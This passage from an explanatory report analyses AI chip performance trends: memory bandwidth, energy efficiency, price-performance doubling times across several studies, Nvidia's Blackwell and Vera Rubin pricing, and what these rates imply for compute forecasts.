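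As a result, fast chips often sit idle while data arrives from memory. A language model with 70 billion weights in a 16-bit format takes up 140 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight from memory and use it for one multiplication and one addition. Blackwell Ultra can read 7,700 gigabytes per second, so reading the weights takes about 18 milliseconds. The 140 billion operations take about 0.06 milliseconds at peak speed, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

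Companies get around this by serving many users at once, since a chip that has read a weight can apply it to every user's text. Blackwell Ultra can do about 290 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, compared with 4.5 for the C870. In this example it would need to serve about 290 users together to keep its arithmetic units busy, and more in practice because each user's conversation adds data to read. Shorter number formats speed up the arithmetic and also the reading, since halving the bits per weight lets the same connection carry twice as many weights.

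A trend in FLOP/s would show no progress between Nvidia's H100 and H200, which have the same peak speed, even though the H200 has better memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth for the H200, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing VC, reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much output as the H100 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high, so much of the remaining gain probably comes from its larger memory, which lets it serve more users at once.

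Large models need many chips working together, and the connections between chips can also limit performance. PCI Express, the standard connection inside a computer, went from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023, doubling only every six years. Nvidia's own connection, NVLink, reached 900 gigabytes per second on the H100. Partly because of such limits, training typically achieves 20 to 70 percent of peak performance, according to Epoch AI.

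In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that rates chips for inference using their memory and connections as well as their FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips must therefore offer more inference capacity per FLOP/s than older ones, so chips have recently improved faster at this kind of work than in peak speed.

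### Energy efficiency and power

Estimates of growth in energy efficiency vary as widely as those of growth in speed, for similar reasons. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that ordinary FP32 speed per watt doubled every 3.0 years. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, estimated that the efficiency of leading chips doubled every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed per watt, with tensor cores included, doubled every 1.57 years for the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year.

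Epoch AI's November overview gives both a growth rate of 40 percent a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but these figures don't agree. Growth of 40 percent a year implies a doubling time of 2.1 years, and the growth rate would have to be 29 percent for doubling to take 2.7 years. The overview also says that the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which implies a doubling time of 2.5 years.

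Efficiency has not kept up with speed, so the fastest chips draw more power. The C870 was rated at 171 watts, and Blackwell Ultra is rated at 1,100. Better efficiency accounts for a factor of roughly 1,000 in the 6,429-fold gain above, and higher power accounts for the remaining factor of 6.4. Power rose much more slowly across all 102 GPUs, because a standard expansion card can draw only about 300 watts and most models stay within that limit.

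A chip's rated power and peak speed do not perfectly predict its power draw and speed in use. Nvidia calculates peak speed at the boost clock, which a GPU can sustain only for a limited time before it gets too hot and slows down. Actual efficiency may therefore be lower than the specifications imply.

### A forecast of where transistor limits end the trend

Epoch AI's 2022 forecast, *Predicting GPU Performance*, estimated when GPUs would stop improving because transistors could shrink no further. It used data on 1,948 GPUs and found that transistor size and the number of cores (separate processing units) explained almost all past progress. It then extended both trends until each reached a limit. Transistors would stop shrinking at roughly 0.7 to 3 nanometres. Designers could still add cores after that by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores became too small to work well.

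The researchers ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions about the limits. The median date was 2030 for the end of shrinking and 2033 for the end of growth in cores. They expected performance to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in FP32 without tensor cores.

At the end of 2026 it is too early to judge the predicted dates, but AMD's MI300X had already entered the predicted range of speeds in 2023, at 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the bottom of the range was too low. AMD's higher figure also suggests that Nvidia's nearly flat FP32 speeds, which resemble the predicted plateau, reflect Nvidia's priorities rather than the limits of transistors.

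The researchers also used the name of the manufacturing process as their measure of transistor size. Process names no longer closely match real dimensions, so the predicted date for reaching a size limit in nanometres is less certain. The model does not account for stacking circuits in three dimensions.

The prediction's most important omission was tensor cores. Blackwell Ultra's tensor cores already exceed the top of the predicted range, reaching 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in TF32 and about twice that in FP16. Ordinary FP32 performance could level off as predicted while the speed that matters for AI continued to rise.

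## How much performance a dollar buys

A chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much gives a company with a fixed budget no more total performance, because the company can afford only half as many. Large AI jobs run on thousands of chips, so buyers usually care less about the speed of each chip than about price-performance, which is peak performance divided by price. Forecasters also care about price-performance, because the computing power companies buy in a year equals the money they spend times the performance they get per dollar, and predicting it requires estimates of both.

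Price-performance has grown more slowly than speed because the chips have become more expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs rose 14.8 percent a year between 2007 and 2025. Prices in their data ranged from $1,300 to $55,000.

### The 2022 estimate

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), writing for Epoch AI, merged two older datasets into a single dataset of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. They left out GPUs from before 2006, which predate general-purpose computing on graphics chips and mostly lack published speeds. Previous estimates of the doubling time for GPU price-performance had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

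| GPUs | Number | Doubling time of FP32 speed per dollar (years) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| Used in machine learning research | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54 to 3.52 |

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu chose about 2.5 years as their estimate of how long GPU performance per dollar takes to double, even though they were studying AI and the GPUs used for AI had improved faster. They suspected that the faster trend partly reflected changes in what researchers bought. The older GPUs in the machine learning group offered average performance per dollar for their time, while the newest were among the best available. A laboratory that switches from average GPUs to the best ones will see its performance per dollar rise quickly even if the whole market improves slowly. The machine learning group was also small, and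 its trend did not differ significantly from the trend for all GPUs.

They then compared their result with the 2018 version of Huang's law, which has a doubling time of 1.08 years, and called the law "strongly overstated". They acknowledged that the comparison is loose, since Huang was talking about speed and not speed per dollar. The distinction hardly matters in this dataset. Speed alone doubled every 2.31 years, so prices rose by just under 2 percent a year and buyers got nearly all the benefit of faster chips.

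A more serious mismatch is that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured peak FP32 speed, which leaves out both tensor cores and the switch to shorter number formats. Doubling every 2.46 years for fifteen years gives a 68-fold gain. Epoch AI found an average eightfold speedup from ordinary FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores, which would raise the gain to about 550-fold, equivalent to doubling every 1.65 years. This correction is rough, because chips with tensor cores may also have cost more, but it shows how much the choice of FP32 can matter. For the 91 GPUs with FP16 data, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found a doubling time of 2.3 years, but the interval of 1.69 to 3.62 years is too wide to rule out much faster progress.

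### Counting tensor cores

Del Sozzo and colleagues, who included tensor cores in their performance figures, found that dense FP16 performance per dollar rose 40.8 percent a year, doubling every 2.0 years. The growth rate was 49.7 percent with structured sparsity and 31.3 percent for FP32, which doubled every 2.5 years.

The dataset includes prices for only 68 of its 102 GPUs. Nvidia does not usually announce a retail price for its top datacenter chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals, so even the available prices may not match what buyers paid. The prices are also in nominal dollars, and adjusting for inflation would show somewhat faster progress.

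Estimates based on FP32 agree surprisingly well. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite work by Martin Baily and colleagues, who found that the cost of FP32 performance, not counting tensor cores, fell by about 24 percent a year across a broad range of Nvidia and AMD GPUs. At that rate, a dollar buys 1.32 times as much performance each year (1 / 0.76), which again means doubling every 2.5 years. FP32 speeds grew much faster in the MIT group's sample than in Baily's, partly because the MIT figures include tensor cores, but its chip prices also grew faster.

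### Weighting chips by what buyers spent

None of these estimates takes sales into account. In 2026 Epoch AI published a measure that does. It covers 24 accelerators and gives more weight to those on which buyers spent more. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the total performance of the chips sold by their total price:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

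TPP stands for Total Processing Performance, a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 2,000 trillion in FP8 has a TPP of 16,000 trillion in both formats. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, which leaves its TPP unchanged.

By this measure, performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate it doubled every 1.7 years, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. In nominal dollars it grew 45 percent a year, close to the MIT group's 41 percent.

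Price-performance grew very unevenly. It rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, as most of the money went to the H100 and H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation, which accounted for almost 80 percent of spending by the end of 2025. This three-year period is a weak basis for a long-term trend because it includes only one big change of generation.

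Export rules also affected the average. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American restrictions on sales to China, and it offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. In early 2025 the H20 accounted for about a tenth of spending and lowered the average by roughly 9 percent. By the end of the year its sales had stopped, which raised the average without any improvement in technology.

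### How much depends on FP4

Epoch AI illustrates the longer trend by comparing the P100 of 2016 with the GB300, the version of Blackwell Ultra that Nvidia sells in large racks. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much after inflation but has about 200 times the performance, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

Part of that lead comes from FP4. The cloud company Verda lists the GB300's dense speed as 15,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 and 5,000 trillion in FP8. Because of this threefold jump, TPP depends on the format after all, and is 60,000 trillion in FP4 but 40,000 trillion in FP8. Epoch AI's figures match the FP4 value.

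Using FP8 instead reduces the GB300's lead over the P100 from 200-fold to about 133-fold in performance, and from 37-fold to about 25-fold in performance per dollar. Over nine years, that means performance per dollar doubled every 1.9 years rather than every 1.7.

Which of Nvidia's two main Blackwell products offers more performance per dollar depends on the number format. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the GB300 is no faster than the older GB200 in FP8 or 16-bit formats, and its advantages are FP4 speed and memory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300. A buyer who needs only FP8 therefore gets less performance per dollar from the newer chip.

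Recalculating the trend from Epoch AI's published quarterly figures, using the GB300's FP8 speed and leaving every other chip unchanged, lowers growth from 49 to about 40 percent a year. The doubling time becomes 2.0 years.

| Estimate | Chips and period | Growth per year (percent) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, FP32 | 470 GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 33 | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP32 including TF32 | 68 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 2007 to 2025 | 31 | 2.5 |
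| Same study, dense FP16 | Same | 41 | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 24 accelerators, 2023 to 2025 | 49 | 1.7 |
| Same data, GB300 counted at its FP8 speed | Same | 40 | 2.0 |

The 49 percent figure suits a company that runs its models in FP4. For work that stays in 8 or 16 bits, a doubling time of about two years is a better guide.

### Nvidia's margin and the price of TPUs

In late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on an H100. Amazon's Trainium2 offered 4.4 times as much. An outside buyer would get less performance per dollar from the Google and Amazon chips than these figures suggest.

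Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres and pay manufacturing partners to produce them. Epoch AI therefore prices a TPU at what Google pays for it, which includes a profit for Google's partner Broadcom but none for Google. The price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit, which is much larger than Broadcom's. The TPU v6e has 93 percent of the H100's 8-bit speed, but Epoch AI puts its price at $4,059, compared with $25,000 for the H100.

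The comparison changes considerably when it uses Nvidia's production costs instead of its prices. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make. Its dense FP8 speed of 4,500 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 36,000 trillion, or 5.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar of production cost. The TPU v6e, from about the same time, provides 3.6 trillion per dollar of Google's purchase price. That price includes Broadcom's profit, which explains some of the difference, but much of the TPU's apparent advantage over Nvidia clearly comes from Nvidia's margin.

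A seller's margin also affects price-performance trends. If competition forced Nvidia to cut prices, price-performance would jump without any improvement in the chips. It falls when a shortage lets a seller charge more. Epoch AI's measure would capture only part of either change because it assigns most chips a single price for their whole time on sale. The exception is the H100, whose assumed price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

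### Vera Rubin and the memory shortage

Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, was on sale by late 2026. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion FP4 operations per second for each Rubin GPU, but this counts sparsity; the dense figure is 35,000 trillion. Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia charges large cloud companies $55,000 per GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, puts the increase in GPU cost over Blackwell at 57 percent.

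Companies mostly buy these GPUs in racks of 72 that also include CPUs, memory, networking and cooling. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack costs about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. The next table shows Rubin's speed gain divided by its price increase, for the GPU alone and for the rack.

| Format | GB300 (trillion FLOP/s, dense) | Rubin (trillion FLOP/s, dense) | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar of GPU | Gain per dollar of rack |
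|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| FP8 | 5,000 | 17,500 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| FP16 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Rubin is a large improvement in FP8, but buyers who use FP16 get about the same performance per dollar of GPU as before and less per dollar of rack. Seventy-two GPUs at $55,000 each cost about $4 million, half the price of the rack, so a trend based on chip prices leaves out much of what buyers pay.

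The rack prices are uncertain. Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, which draws on purchase orders from 2026, puts a GB300 rack at about $5 million. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* reports estimates of up to $8.8 million for a Rubin rack. Across these prices, the Rubin rack delivers 1.6 to 2.2 times as much FP8 performance per dollar as the GB300 rack. Its FP16 performance per dollar ranges from about a quarter lower to almost the same.

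Memory is one reason for the higher price. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack contains about $2 million worth of memory, 435 percent more than a GB300 rack (the 485 in the headline appears to be a mistake). That implies about $370,000 worth in the GB300 rack, so memory accounts for roughly $1.6 million of the $3.8 million difference between the racks.

The shortage of memory chips explains only part of that. A Rubin rack has 54 terabytes of main memory for its CPUs, compared with 17 in a GB300 rack. At $8 per gigabyte, which Tom's Hardware cites as Nvidia's cost in early 2026, the extra capacity adds about $300,000. The rack also holds at least $1 million of flash storage, while Blackwell racks had almost none. Still, the extra memory makes the rack's cost more sensitive to the shortage. Each further dollar per gigabyte adds $54,000 for the CPUs' memory alone.

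Nvidia makes a far more favourable claim, that a Rubin rack can run a particular language model at one-tenth of a GB200 rack's cost per token in applications that need fast replies. A GB200 rack cost about $3.2 million to $3.5 million. If hardware were the only cost, a Rubin rack would have to produce more than 20 times as many tokens to meet the claim, but its peak FP4 speed is only 3.5 times as high. Faster memory and better connections between chips could explain part of the gap, since both matter a lot when replies must be fast. Nvidia also notes that its performance figures may change, so the claim is weak evidence about price-performance in general.

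### What the rates mean for forecasts

Small differences in doubling time become large over a decade, as the next table shows.

| Doubling time (years) | Basis | Gain over ten years | Later price of hardware that costs $1 billion today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | FP32 price-performance | 16-fold | $62 million |
| 1.7 | Spending-weighted price-performance | 59-fold | $17 million |
| 1.08 | Huang's 2018 claim about speed | 610-fold | $1.6 million |

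Using Huang's law to forecast price-performance would make future computing look about ten times cheaper than the estimated doubling time of 1.7 years does. That estimate is also highly uncertain, since its interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years corresponds to a gain of between 140-fold and 20-fold over ten years.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines used such a rate to predict when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system. Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take using comparisons with the human brain. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu note that the forecast assumed price-performance would double about every 2.5 years around 2025. Cotra considered this slower than Moore's law but faster than the doubling every three to four years seen between about 2008 and 2018.

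The 2022 result of 2.46 years fits Cotra's assumption almost exactly, though Cotra was interested in the total computation a dollar buys, which also depends on how long a chip stays in use. A 16-fold gain takes about ten years if price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, but 6.8 years if it doubles every 1.7 years. The predicted date would usually move by less than this difference, since the forecast also includes growth in spending and more efficient training methods.

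Recent growth in computing power has come more from higher spending than from better price-performance. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing that by the 1.49-fold annual growth in price-performance implies that spending grew by about 68 percent a year.

The split is approximate because the 2.5-fold rate starts in 2024 and continues into 2026, while the price-performance figure covers 2023 to 2025. The two also treat FP4 differently, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts computing power in dense 8-bit operations, so the GB300's FP4 speed does not add to its total. Epoch AI's quarterly figures allow a closer comparison. From the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, spending grew 76 percent a year, and price-performance grew 50 percent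 a year with the GB300 counted at its FP8 speed. Together these give 2.6-fold growth a year, close to the 2.5-fold estimate, and spending accounts for somewhat more than half of it.

In 2023 the imbalance was much greater. Computing power sold grew at a rate of about sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI, while price-performance barely changed, so nearly all the growth came from buying more chips. Training individual models shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year and the cost 3.5-fold, so computation per dollar grows only about 1.4-fold a year.

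Spending cannot keep growing this fast indefinitely. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If spending levelled off and price-performance kept improving at its recent pace, the computing power sold each quarter would double every 1.7 to 2 years instead of every nine months.
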